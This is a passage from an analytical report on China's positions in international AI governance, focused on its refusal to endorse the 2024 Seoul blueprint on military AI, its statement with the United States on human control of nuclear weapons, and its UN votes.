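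In this tradition, the phrase is about whom a government should serve, and does not by itself give an individual a claim against the government. China's explanation in the initiative fits that usage, because it is almost entirely about people collectively. The goal is the common well-being of humanity, and the conditions are "social security" and respect for humanity's "rights and interests". The Chinese term translated as "social security", 社会安全, means the safety of society, not pensions and benefits.

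In Western texts, "human-centric" more often refers to individual rights. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 aims to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting the rights in the EU's charter. It lets people complain to a regulator and, for certain high-risk systems, demand an explanation of a decision that affects them. *Yi ren wei ben* gives Chinese citizens no comparable rights. However, the AI Act excludes military systems, so neither its "human-centric" nor the Chinese initiative's "people-centered" is a rule for weapons.

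The difference between the European and Chinese texts is one of emphasis. European texts also mention well-being, and in the initiative China called for protecting personal privacy and avoiding discrimination. In 2019 China joined the other G20 members in backing AI principles that include "human-centred values" and respect for human rights. In September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council that the people-centered approach means raising humanity's well-being while respecting "human dignity, rights and interests", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025).

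The emphasis can matter in war. A targeting system might make fewer mistakes than soldiers, and so reduce total civilian deaths, but select and attack people without anyone reviewing its choices. A government that cares mainly about collective welfare could call this system people-centered. A critic who starts from individual rights would ask whether a machine should be allowed to decide to kill a particular person, even if fewer civilians die overall.

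In China's later military texts, "people-centered" covers more than welfare. China's 2025 submission puts human responsibility, human control of "relevant weapon systems", and respect for human dignity and human rights under that heading. The 2021 position paper had dealt with control under technological security. So "people-centered" implies human control of weapons in China's military texts from 2025 on, but not in the initiative, where the recommendation on the people-centered approach doesn't mention control.

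### Equal rights, exclusive groups and the UN

Several recommendations concern who may develop AI and who makes the rules. All countries, regardless of size, strength or social system, should have "equal rights to develop and use AI". China opposed "forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries from developing AI", along with technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures". The initiative did not name the United States, which had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China the day before Xi's speech.

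The Chinese text is harsher than the English translation and, taken literally, narrower. It objects to groups that "maliciously" (恶意) obstruct other countries and to "maliciously" cutting off the AI supply chain, and the translation omits the word both times. In either language, the objection fits an export-control coalition much better than a group of states that agree on rules for their own armies. The American Political Declaration did not stop China from developing anything, so anyone who calls the states that endorsed it an exclusive group in the initiative's sense has to argue that rules written by a few countries will eventually hold back the rest.

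The initiative's claim to equal rights is a problem for the broader reading. If "AI" includes weapons in the sentence on human control, it presumably includes them in the claim to equal rights too, which would give every country an equal right to develop and use military AI.

China wanted AI governance to be based on "wide participation and consensus-based decision-making", with respect for differences between countries' policies. It supported "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI", a more cautious commitment than supporting the institution itself. Foreign Minister Wang Yi went further in September 2024, when he called for a UN mechanism open to all countries and said that AI should not become a tool for hegemony, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi Attends the High-level Meeting on International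 Cooperation on Capacity-building* (2024).

Chinese officials could cite these claims to decline a text that a limited group of states had drafted outside the UN. After the Seoul summit that month, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman referred to China's principles of AI governance, as Global Times reported. But the claims do not require China to refuse such texts, since it endorsed the Hague call and the Bletchley declaration, neither of which came from the UN.

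China has also departed from the UN route. On July 16, 2026, governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 founding members (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). Caixin Global (2026) describes it as an independent body outside the UN system, whose founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil. China can answer that the organization follows the principles of the UN Charter and is open to all countries, though the United States had also said that its declaration was open to all countries.

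A UN institution with real authority would need American cooperation, which has become less likely. In 2024 the United States was one of more than 140 co-sponsors of a Chinese-led General Assembly resolution on helping countries build AI skills and capacity, according to New Atlas. But in September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

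Foreign commentators paid more attention to these claims than to the sentence on military AI. Eto, a China specialist at a Tokyo research institute, wrote in *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives* that the document was short and "lacks depth". She placed it alongside Xi's earlier initiatives on development, security and civilization, and noted that China had written it from the standpoint of developing countries despite its own advanced technology. She inferred that Beijing sees rule-making as a competition and wants those countries on its side. The decision to announce the initiative at the Belt and Road Forum supports her inference. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* found that China had borrowed British and American language on testing models and managing risk while protecting its own access to technology. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute,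 an American group that warns of humans losing control of advanced AI, took a friendlier view and included the initiative in its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*.

### The follow-up documents

China has since issued a series of documents on AI governance, mostly at the yearly World AI Conference in Shanghai. Cai (2024), in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, wrote that the first, the Shanghai Declaration of July 2024, was meant to extend and implement the initiative. The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) repeats the initiative's warning about terrorists and criminals almost word for word but omits the appeal to armies that followed it.

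The thirteen points of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) cover computing power, data, energy, technical standards and similar subjects. The topic of human control returned in July 2026, when Xi addressed the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in person. He called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under human control (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026), and the organizers repeated the demand in the *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026).

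| Document | Human control | "People-centered" | Military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiative, October 2023 | AI "always remains under human control" | Yes | One sentence |
| Shanghai Declaration, July 2024 | "human decision-making and supervision" when using AI to prevent AI risks | Yes | No mention |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Only "controllability" | No, but "in service of humanity" | No mention |
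| Xi's speech, July 2026 | AI "always under human control" | Yes | No mention |
| Chair's statement, July 2026 | AI "always remains under human control" | Yes | No mention |

Chinese ministries released two more action plans at the 2026 conference. One is about cooperation, and its subjects include data, computing power, open-source software and training, according to the summary in China Daily's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). The other is about ethics and covers risk tiers and the life cycle of AI systems, according to Fudan University's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026). Neither summary mentions military use.

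China has not explained why the military sentence disappeared. The most likely reason is a division of labor, since economic ministries and industry shape much of the Shanghai agenda, while diplomats discuss weapons in Geneva and New York. Shen followed this division in his October 2025 statement to the First Committee, presenting the initiative and the 2025 action plan as China's contribution to AI governance in general and then setting out separate principles for military AI. The UN makes a similar distinction, and its General Assembly meeting on AI governance in September 2025 left out military uses. But the 2026 conference drew representatives from more than 100 countries and international organizations, and its chair's statement called for human control of AI without mentioning weapons.

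## September 2024: the Seoul blueprint and China's refusal

The second REAIM summit took place in Seoul on September 9 and 10, 2024, nineteen months after China had endorsed the call to action in The Hague. The governments there produced a more detailed text, the Blueprint for Action, which includes a sentence on human control over nuclear weapons. China took part in the ministerial meeting but did not endorse the blueprint and gave no reason.

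### Who attended and who endorsed

South Korea's foreign and defense ministries organized the summit, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and Britain as co-hosts. The organizers again did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024). Communications of the ACM's *Global Blueprint for Regulating Military AI Proving Elusive* therefore wrongly lists Russia among the participants that refused to back the text.

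Reports of the result range from 60 endorsers among 100 countries to 61 among 96. The best figure for the day itself is 61, from the host government's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2024). Lee's Reuters story, *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, gives "about 60". An earlier version, *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*, said the number was not yet clear. Palayer and Bruun (2025) count 63 endorsers in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook. Two more states had presumably joined after the summit, as the blueprint invites them to do.

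The attendance figures vary because some include all participants and others only governments. The summit drew 1,952 participants from 96 countries, including 38 officials of ministerial rank, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a republished Korea Herald report. Many of the participants came from companies, universities and international organizations. The South Korean ministry says representatives of "over 90" governments attended the ministerial roundtable. Reuters reported "roughly 30" holdouts, which matches a little over 90 governments minus the 61 endorsers. Communications of the ACM gave the share of holdouts as "over a third", which matches 35 of the 96 countries.

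China sent a delegation to the summit, led by Ma Shengkun, who had previewed the 2021 position paper at Tsinghua University. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) also brought a group of Chinese experts, at the South Korean Foreign Ministry's invitation. According to CISS (2024), the center held its own session on military AI with speakers from Peking University, UNIDIR and the American AI company Anthropic, among others. Its deputy director, Xiao Qian, said at another session that unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts could build trust. The blueprint does not appear in the center's account of the summit.

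### What the endorsers agreed to

The blueprint, published as REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024), is non-binding. Its twenty points fall into three groups, on international security, responsible use and future governance.

In the first group, the endorsers recognize that AI could make attacks more precise and help protect civilians, but could also contribute to arms races, miscalculation and escalation. They single out five uses: weapons, software that supports combat decisions, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. China's 2021 sentence on human control is narrower and refers only to "relevant weapon systems".

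In the fifth point, endorsers stress the need to keep AI from helping states or terrorists spread weapons of mass destruction. They also call it "especially crucial" to keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to "informing and executing" a state's decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. In the sixth point, they call for strong measures to keep military AI away from "irresponsible actors", without saying who these are. They add that such measures should not undermine fair access to AI for non-military purposes.

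The second group contains the general rules on the human role. Humans remain responsible and accountable for the use and effects of military AI and can never transfer this responsibility to machines. States need to maintain "appropriate human involvement" in developing, deploying and using AI, including "appropriate measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force". People who work with a system should be able to understand, explain and trace its outputs.

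The blueprint uses "appropriate" twice in its sentence on human involvement but does not define it. A government could meet the standard by having an officer approve each target, or by having one officer supervise a swarm. The sentence also uses both "human judgement" and "control", so governments that prefer either term can accept it.

The endorsers made few promises. They committed to "further discussions" on measures such as testing, national oversight, continuous monitoring and training, but not to adopting any of them. They encouraged legal reviews, exchanges of information and confidence-building measures, but named no particular measure, such as a hotline or advance notice of tests. The blueprint does not require states to report on what they do.

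In the third group, the endorsers promise to continue the dialogue and to help developing countries take part. They acknowledge other efforts, including the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, two UN disarmament bodies and the US-led Political Declaration, and say that all of them should complement one another. In Cho (2024), *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, the South Korean foreign minister said the next task was to turn the principles into "concrete actions". An expert commission set up after the first summit was due to deliver recommendations in 2025. By the end of 2024, no government had announced that it would host a third summit, according to Palayer and Bruun.

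| Subject | Hague call, 2023 (China endorsed) | Seoul blueprint, 2024 (China did not) | China's position paper, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Humans "remain responsible and accountable for decisions" | The same, and machines can never take over responsibility | Humans bear final responsibility |
| Human role | Oversight, allowing for limits of time and capacity | "Appropriate human involvement", with measures on judgment and control | Weapons "must be under human control" |
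| Nuclear weapons | No mention | Human control and involvement in all critical actions | No mention |
| AI and the spread of weapons of mass destruction | No mention | States should prevent AI from contributing to it | Asks states to limit the proliferation of military AI itself |
| Practical measures | National frameworks and exchanges of good practice | Further talks on testing and oversight; encouragement of legal reviews and confidence-building | Risk management by tiers, operator training, policy dialogue |

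Dutch Defense Minister Ruben Brekelmans told Reuters that the first summit had been about "creating shared understanding" and that governments were now "getting more towards action". His examples were risk assessments, human control and confidence-building. His description fits the direction of the talks better than it fits the blueprint's text, which mostly names subjects for later work. According to DW, Brekelmans himself posted on X that there were "no principles and agreements yet" and that these were needed "to confront countries that break rules".

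RSIS's *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), a commentary from a Singaporean school of international studies, welcomes the blueprint as a step forward but criticizes it for lacking guidance on implementation. Legal reviews, for example, are hard to carry out because few countries have the expertise, and harder still for AI, which is not a countable object like a missile. The commentary singles out three of the blueprint's points: nuclear weapons, legal reviews and data governance. The Hague call had already asked for mechanisms to govern data, as Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025) note in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*.

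Most of the blueprint is close to what China had already accepted or proposed. The clause on responsibility repeats one of the guiding principles that China and the other CCW parties adopted in 2019. The demand that AI be "human-centric" resembles China's "people-centered approach", and help for developing countries is a regular Chinese theme. The blueprint calls for weaker control over conventional weapons than China's own paper does.

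### One sentence and the headlines about it

The wording of the nuclear sentence comes from the American, British and French working paper of 2022 and the first version of the Political Declaration. The United States later removed it from the declaration. Su and colleagues trace the removal to American consultations with allies, which suggested that the subject needed "much more discussion". Palayer and Bruun report that some states were reluctant to support the declaration because they saw the passage as legitimizing nuclear weapons.

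The Seoul blueprint repeated the wording but added a qualification, "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". This was probably meant for the states that had objected before. It does not address the concerns of a nuclear-armed state that worries about what the rest of the sentence requires.

The sentence covers more than the decision to launch. "Informing" a decision could include analyzing the radar and satellite data that leaders use to judge whether an attack is under way. "Executing" it could include sending the order and launching the missile. People would have to stay involved in the critical parts of this process, but the blueprint doesn't specify which parts are critical or define "human control and involvement". For example, an officer who has two minutes to confirm a computer's warning is involved but may have little control.

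Fortune's headline for an AFP report, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), is based on this one sentence and is misleading. The blueprint covers military AI in general, and the nuclear sentence is part of one of its twenty points. That sentence requires human control only over the critical steps, so it does not ban AI from nuclear forces. The blueprint is also non-binding and sets out no sanctions for violations, as the Fortune report acknowledged. GZERO Media made a similar mistake when it described the whole blueprint as a promise to keep nuclear weapons "solely in human control".

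China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, which included a commitment to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it did not say that this commitment was the reason. Two months later, Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that humans should keep that control, so the refusal in Seoul did not mean that Beijing wanted machines to make the decision.

### What China said

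Xinhua reported Ma's remarks, as quoted in Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). He said that all countries, "especially the major powers", should be prudent and responsible in their military use of AI, respect other countries' security concerns, avoid misperception and miscalculation, and prevent an arms race. He encouraged states to assess risks, train personnel and manage systems by grade, which is equivalent to the "tiered" regulation in the 2021 paper.

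None of this conflicts with the blueprint, whose endorsers also warn of arms races and miscalculation and want better training. The two differ mainly in emphasis, as Ma put a special burden on major powers, whereas the blueprint addresses all states alike. But the Hague call had not singled out the major powers either, and China had endorsed it. In the passage closest to Ma's remark about security concerns, the blueprint's endorsers acknowledge that states come from different security environments. The published summary of Ma's remarks mentions neither nuclear weapons nor human control.

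At the ministerial roundtable, China said it had already launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). The Chinese embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to AFP's request for comment.

The Foreign Ministry addressed the summit on September 11. In the transcript, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), a reporter from the Chinese broadcaster Dragon TV noted that China had attended and asked for details. Mao replied that China had sent a delegation "upon invitation". She listed five principles it had presented:

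- a prudent and responsible attitude
- developing AI for good
- a people-centered approach
- agile governance, meaning rules that can adapt as the technology changes
- upholding multilateralism

Mao said the other parties had recognized these principles well and that China would remain "open and constructive". She did not mention the blueprint. Fox News (2024) wrote that she did not explain China's decision when "pressed for details", but nobody in the transcript pressed her. The only reporter who asked about the summit did not mention the blueprint, and the foreign reporters who spoke asked about trade, floods in Vietnam and naval exercises.

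Her last principle, multilateralism, comes closest to explaining the refusal. Chinese officials often use the word for rule-making centered on the UN, and Mao also wanted an "open, just and effective mechanism" for security governance. She may have meant that the Seoul summit fell short of this, but she did not say so. She presented the principles as China's contribution to the summit rather than as objections to its outcome. The five principles did not include human control, although China had demanded it since 2021.

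Chinese state media also did not explain why China declined to back the document. Global Times complained that Reuters and other foreign outlets had "hyped" the decision, but did not dispute or defend it.

### Which explanations fit

Outside analysts have offered several motives for China's refusal. The Hague summit is a useful test of them because it was also held outside the UN, hosted by American allies, and closed to Russia, and the United States had already restricted chip exports to China. None of these conditions alone can explain why China endorsed the Hague text but declined the Seoul one.

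The nuclear sentence passes this test best because it was new. According to the White House, China had already refused to make such a commitment. GZERO Media reported that in the summer of 2024 Tarun Chhabra, a technology official on the US National Security Council, called on all countries to make it. Endorsing the sentence in September would have looked like giving in to an American demand.

APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry 'Impedes' Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* quotes Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, who told the South China Morning Post that China might fear pressure to reveal more about its nuclear weapons and the systems that command them. The blueprint doesn't require such disclosure, but once a government has promised human control over "all actions critical to informing" a decision, others can ask which actions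 it means and who performs them. Su and colleagues note that nuclear-armed states differ in how they authorize a launch and how much they reveal about their chains of command.

Chinese experts seem to have had few objections to the principle itself. Tong Zhao said the country's nuclear policy specialists had largely supported keeping AI out of decisions to authorize nuclear use. APLN's policy brief *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* later recommended that the Chinese and American leaders reaffirm human control of nuclear weapons. If the sentence was the obstacle, China more likely objected to its breadth, its authorship or the scrutiny it might bring than to the idea that people should decide. Xi's later agreement with Biden fits this reading because, as RSIS pointed out, it covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not AI elsewhere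 in nuclear command.

However, Tong Zhao said it was "hard to tell" whether the nuclear sentence was the main reason. He pointed to the blueprint's many other general commitments, which he thought China was not ready to make. The blueprint's text only modestly supports this explanation. On most practical measures the endorsers promised to talk, which is a weaker commitment than those in the Political Declaration. Ma also recommended some of the same measures in Seoul.

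A more plausible explanation is that China feared future commitments. Cho wanted to turn the principles into concrete actions, and Brekelmans wanted rules that would let governments confront those who broke them. A government that expected stricter demands at the next summit had a reason not to go beyond what it had agreed to at The Hague. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR called the blueprint "an incremental step forward" and warned that going too fast could put many countries off.

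The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada attributed China's position partly to its preference for UN-led frameworks over agreements it regards as Western-dominated. There is good evidence that China has this preference. Mao praised multilateralism, and on July 1, 2024 the General Assembly had adopted China's own resolution on helping countries build AI capacity. The blueprint's organizers planned to take the subject to the General Assembly that autumn, and China did not vote against the resolution that followed or abstain on it. But that resolution omitted the blueprint's passage on weapons of mass destruction, according to Palayer and Bruun. Because both the forum and the text had changed, we cannot tell from China's vote which of the two had mattered in Seoul. China had endorsed the Hague call, which also came from a summit outside the UN, so it was willing to support at least some texts from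 such summits.

Explaining China's refusal by the hosts' ties to Washington runs into the same difficulty. Tong Zhao thought Beijing might not want to support a mostly Western-led event organized by a US ally, or a proposal it knew Russia opposed. South Korea, Britain and the Netherlands are US treaty allies, and Washington had named Kenya a major non-NATO ally in June 2024. But the Netherlands and South Korea had also run the Hague summit, and they made the group of hosts less Western by adding Kenya and Singapore. According to RSIS, they had also held regional consultations in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago in the first half of 2024.

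China had endorsed both the Hague call and the Bletchley declaration, so Arthur Herman of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, was too sweeping when he told Fox News that China is wary of any international agreement it did not help to design. The blueprint does contain one American element that the Hague call lacked. It acknowledges the Political Declaration, which China had declined to join ten months earlier, as one of several complementary initiatives. Endorsing that acknowledgement would have committed China to nothing, so it was probably an irritant at most.

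Tong Zhao suggested another explanation, that China was delaying its participation in international rules to protest American export controls on computer chips. The timing offers some support, because the Dutch government had extended its licensing rules for chipmaking machines three days before the summit. But similar restrictions had not kept China from endorsing the Hague call. The sixth point of the blueprint may be more relevant than a general wish to protest. Washington defends its chip controls as a way to keep advanced AI from the Chinese military, and it could cite that point's passage on "irresponsible actors" in support. China could cite the same point's protection for non-military access, but the chips have both military and civilian uses, so the text would not settle the argument. No Chinese official is on record as objecting to the "irresponsible actors" passage.

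The broadest explanation is that China wants to keep its options open. Tong Zhao described it as joining international discussions while being "extremely cautious about making specific commitments that might tie its hands". Herman went further, saying that Beijing sees such agreements as attempts to limit its military use of AI. Some evidence supports this explanation. SIPRI found that China is pursuing AI capabilities similar to those of the United States, even though Chinese experts worry that they could weaken nuclear deterrence and speed up escalation. It also noted that China's official policy on AI in nuclear forces remains unclear.

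The explanation that China wanted to keep its freedom of action is hard to test, because it would account for almost any refusal. It is also unclear which options the blueprint would have closed. The endorsers said that responsible use need not hamper research and development, and the United States joined them without giving up its own military AI programs. For conventional weapons, China had already demanded stricter control in its own papers. Only the nuclear sentence clearly went beyond anything China had said about its own forces, so the explanation is most convincing when applied to that sentence.

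### The other states that held back

Palayer and Bruun report that India and Israel, like China, attended the summit without endorsing the blueprint. The other four nuclear-armed states known to have attended, the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan, endorsed it.

Pakistan is the most instructive case because it endorsed the blueprint, including the nuclear sentence, despite being a close partner of China and secretive about its arsenal. India and Israel also refused, but they are weaker evidence than China that the sentence put countries off. Unlike China, they had not endorsed the earlier Hague call, which did not mention nuclear weapons.

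Many of the other countries that did not endorse the blueprint had no nuclear weapons. By January 2025, only three of the ten members of the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN had endorsed it, according to RSIS. These were Brunei, the Philippines and Singapore. Thailand, a US treaty ally, had not. RSIS did not examine why the other governments held back, but it noted that the region's countries differ widely in wealth and military capability.

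## November 2024 to November 2025: a nuclear statement with the United States, UN votes and a white paper

Two months after China declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, during a summit of Pacific Rim economies. Over the next year China voted on military AI at the UN, sent the UN a paper on the subject and published a white paper on arms control. The white paper contains China's clearest official criticism of rules that groups of states write among themselves.

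### The two accounts of Lima

The agreement appears in each government's published summary, or readout, of the meeting. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to consider the risks of military AI and to develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner", China's stock phrase.

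Pekingnology's newsletter post *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reprints both texts. The Chinese readout has almost the same sentence on nuclear weapons, with "stressed" instead of "affirmed", but doesn't mention military AI in general or the risks of AI systems. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), a spokesperson's longer account from the next day, contains all of these points in nearly the American wording. The omissions were therefore probably a matter of editing rather than a sign that Xi had refused to go beyond nuclear weapons.

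Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before and presented it as a step forward on AI safety, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). The nuclear statement does not mention AI, although both governments placed it next to their remarks on the subject. *Reading between the lines*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, treats the statement as the one notable development in an American readout that otherwise resembled the previous year's. It relates the statement to Russia's nuclear threats, which would be a concern even without AI.

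The two leaders promised very little in practice. Neither government defined "human control" or offered a way to check it. Suppose software that analyzes radar data reports incoming missiles and recommends a strike, and a leader has five minutes to respond. If the leader gives the order, a human has made the decision, even if everything the leader knew about the attack came from the software.

Beijing also probably gave up little by promising not to hand the authority to launch nuclear weapons to a machine, because China's leadership keeps that authority for itself. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper the State Council Information Office published a year after the promise, describes the country's nuclear command as "highly centralized". Units follow the orders of the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi commands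 the armed forces.

### What Lima reveals about Seoul

The Lima meeting showed that China did not object in principle to human control over nuclear use, although it had resisted American requests for such a commitment earlier in 2024. Xi may have changed his mind, or he may have saved the concession for a meeting with the American president, where it would bring more credit than adding China's name to a list of about sixty countries. Neither government explained the timing in its account of the meeting.

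It is harder to tell whether China objected in Seoul to the forum or to the text, because Lima differed in both respects. In Lima, Xi dealt with one other government and did not join a group that planned further steps. He also accepted a much narrower sentence than the blueprint's, which covers every action critical to informing and executing a nuclear decision, and he did not have to accept the blueprint's other nineteen points.

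A UN vote in December 2025 is a better test of the two explanations. The General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. This wording is about as broad as the blueprint's, but it came from the UN, where China says such rules should be made. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* reports 118 votes in favor, 9 against and 44 abstentions. It names only the nine states that voted against, and China is not among them. A Chinese vote in favor would suggest that the forum had mattered most in Seoul, while an abstention would suggest that China still disliked broad language on nuclear command.

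The United States, Britain and France voted against the resolution, although they had drafted the original phrase about human control over nuclear decisions in 2022. Russia also voted against it. A government can evidently accept that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons and still reject a particular text about it. China's refusal in Seoul may have been a similar case.

### Three abstentions and a vote in favor

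The UN General Assembly has adopted two separate series of resolutions, one on autonomous weapons since 2023 and one on military AI as a whole since 2024. China abstained on *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) and on the 2024 resolution with the same title, but voted for *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024).

| Subject | Date of adoption | In favor | Against | Abstained | China |
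|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | December 22, 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons | December 2, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons | December 1, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Abstained |
| Military AI | December 24, 2024 | 159 | 2 | 5 | In favor |
| Military AI | December 1, 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Neither against nor abstaining |

The UN named all ten states that voted against the 2025 resolution on military AI or abstained. China was not among them, so it almost certainly voted in favor, though it could have missed the vote. News reports often give different totals because the First Committee votes on each text some weeks before the full Assembly does. For example, Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* counts the committee vote of November 6, 2025.

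China was the only permanent member of the Security Council to abstain on autonomous weapons in all three years. Britain and France voted in favor each time, and Russia voted against each time. The United States voted in favor twice and then against. In 2024 the other abstainers included India, Israel, Iran, Poland and Ukraine, which are unlikely to have all abstained for the same reason.

Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists China among the countries that explained their votes on autonomous weapons that year, but doesn't include what they said. The best evidence of China's reasons is therefore its general statements to the committee. In October 2024 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for autonomous weapons. A year later, the ministry's *Statement by Chinese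 Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) repeated this and supported negotiating a treaty "when the conditions are mature".

These two positions fit the abstentions reasonably well, though better in some years than others. The 2024 resolution led to consultations in New York in May 2025, which took place outside the CCW and gave China no veto. In the 2025 resolution, the Assembly left the work with the CCW, so China could not have objected to the forum. But the Assembly also asked the CCW's parties to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". China may have disliked this pressure to move toward negotiations, since it wanted to agree on a working definition and scope first.

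China accepted a resolution on military AI as a whole from the Netherlands and South Korea, the two governments that had organized the summits in The Hague and Seoul. According to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-made record, Russia objected that the 2025 draft promoted an "exclusively Western approach" based on "responsible use" and gave prominence to the REAIM summits. Analysts have attributed similar complaints to China, but these evidently did not keep it from accepting the resolution. Therefore, neither the two governments' authorship nor the word "responsible" is likely to have determined China's position in Seoul by itself.

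The vote is weaker evidence that China will accept commitments if they come through the UN, because this resolution requires very little. The Dutch delegate described a "step by step approach" and said the sponsors did not presume a fixed endpoint. The resolution's main new element was three days of informal talks in Geneva, where Ambassador Shen Jian spoke in June 2026. A government wary of commitments could support such talks as easily as one that wants UN rules.

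The vote also shows little about states' positions on human control. Mexico voted in favor but regretted the resistance to clear references to "significant human control", probably the interpreter's version of "meaningful". Egypt also voted in favor but objected to the thin language on human control. Human control was one of China's own demands, but China did not explain its vote on this resolution in committee in 2025 and so did not make these criticisms there.

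The United States moved in the opposite direction. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* points out that it had voted for a similar resolution in 2024, but in 2025 it voted against a UN discussion. Its delegate said that the Trump administration would reject all UN efforts to assert control over AI, and welcomed talks on military AI outside the UN. By the end of 2025, the two largest military powers disagreed about where to discuss military AI as well as about the rules. China preferred the UN and had not joined the American declaration.

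### The April 2025 submission

The 2024 resolution on military AI led the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published China's submission in April 2025. It is organized around the five principles that Mao Ning listed after the Seoul summit. Mao gave only the headings, and the submission explains them. Human control appears under the people-centered approach, in almost the same words as in 2021. China also offered to discuss that approach further with other governments and "build consensus" on it.

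Much of the rest repeats the 2021 paper, but China made two additions of some practical value. It called for a risk-based system of testing and assessment, and it asked all countries, apparently including itself, to "establish and improve domestic legal and regulatory systems" in line with their national conditions.

China also wrote that military AI should "respect and protect human dignity and human rights", and in the same sentence asked states to honor "the common values of humanity". This is a stronger reference to rights than several other governments would accept at the UN that autumn, when the United States, Russia and India all objected to applying international human rights law to military AI. China referred to human rights but not to human rights law, so it did not endorse the legal position that those three countries rejected.

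### "Certain country blocs"

The State Council's information office published the white paper on November 27, 2025. One chapter covers security in "emerging fields", meaning outer space, cyberspace and AI. In the chapter's opening paragraph, China criticized the "discriminatory and exclusive" rules, standards and codes of conduct that "certain country blocs" had drawn up. It wrote that such rules "cannot replace universally accepted international norms", much less serve as an excuse for sanctions against other nations.

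This is the clearest official reason China has given for staying out of texts such as the Political Declaration and the Seoul blueprint, but it is indirect. China named no text or bloc, and the sentence covers satellites and hacking as well as military AI. China published it two years after the launch of the Political Declaration and more than a year after the Seoul summit, so it may describe a policy China was already following when those texts came out, or a justification that officials settled on later.

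The criticism fits the Political Declaration best, because one government wrote most of that text and only states that endorse it take part in developing it. The criticism fits the Seoul summit less well, because the organizers had invited China and left out Russia. The blueprint's endorsers also described their work as a complement to the UN's, so they did not claim to replace universal norms. The complaint about sanctions applies better to export controls than to either text, since neither text provides for penalties.

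China endorsed the Hague call, which was no more universal than the blueprint. Either China's view of such texts hardened after 2023, or it objects to them only when they contain something else it dislikes. The white paper does not make clear which explanation is right.

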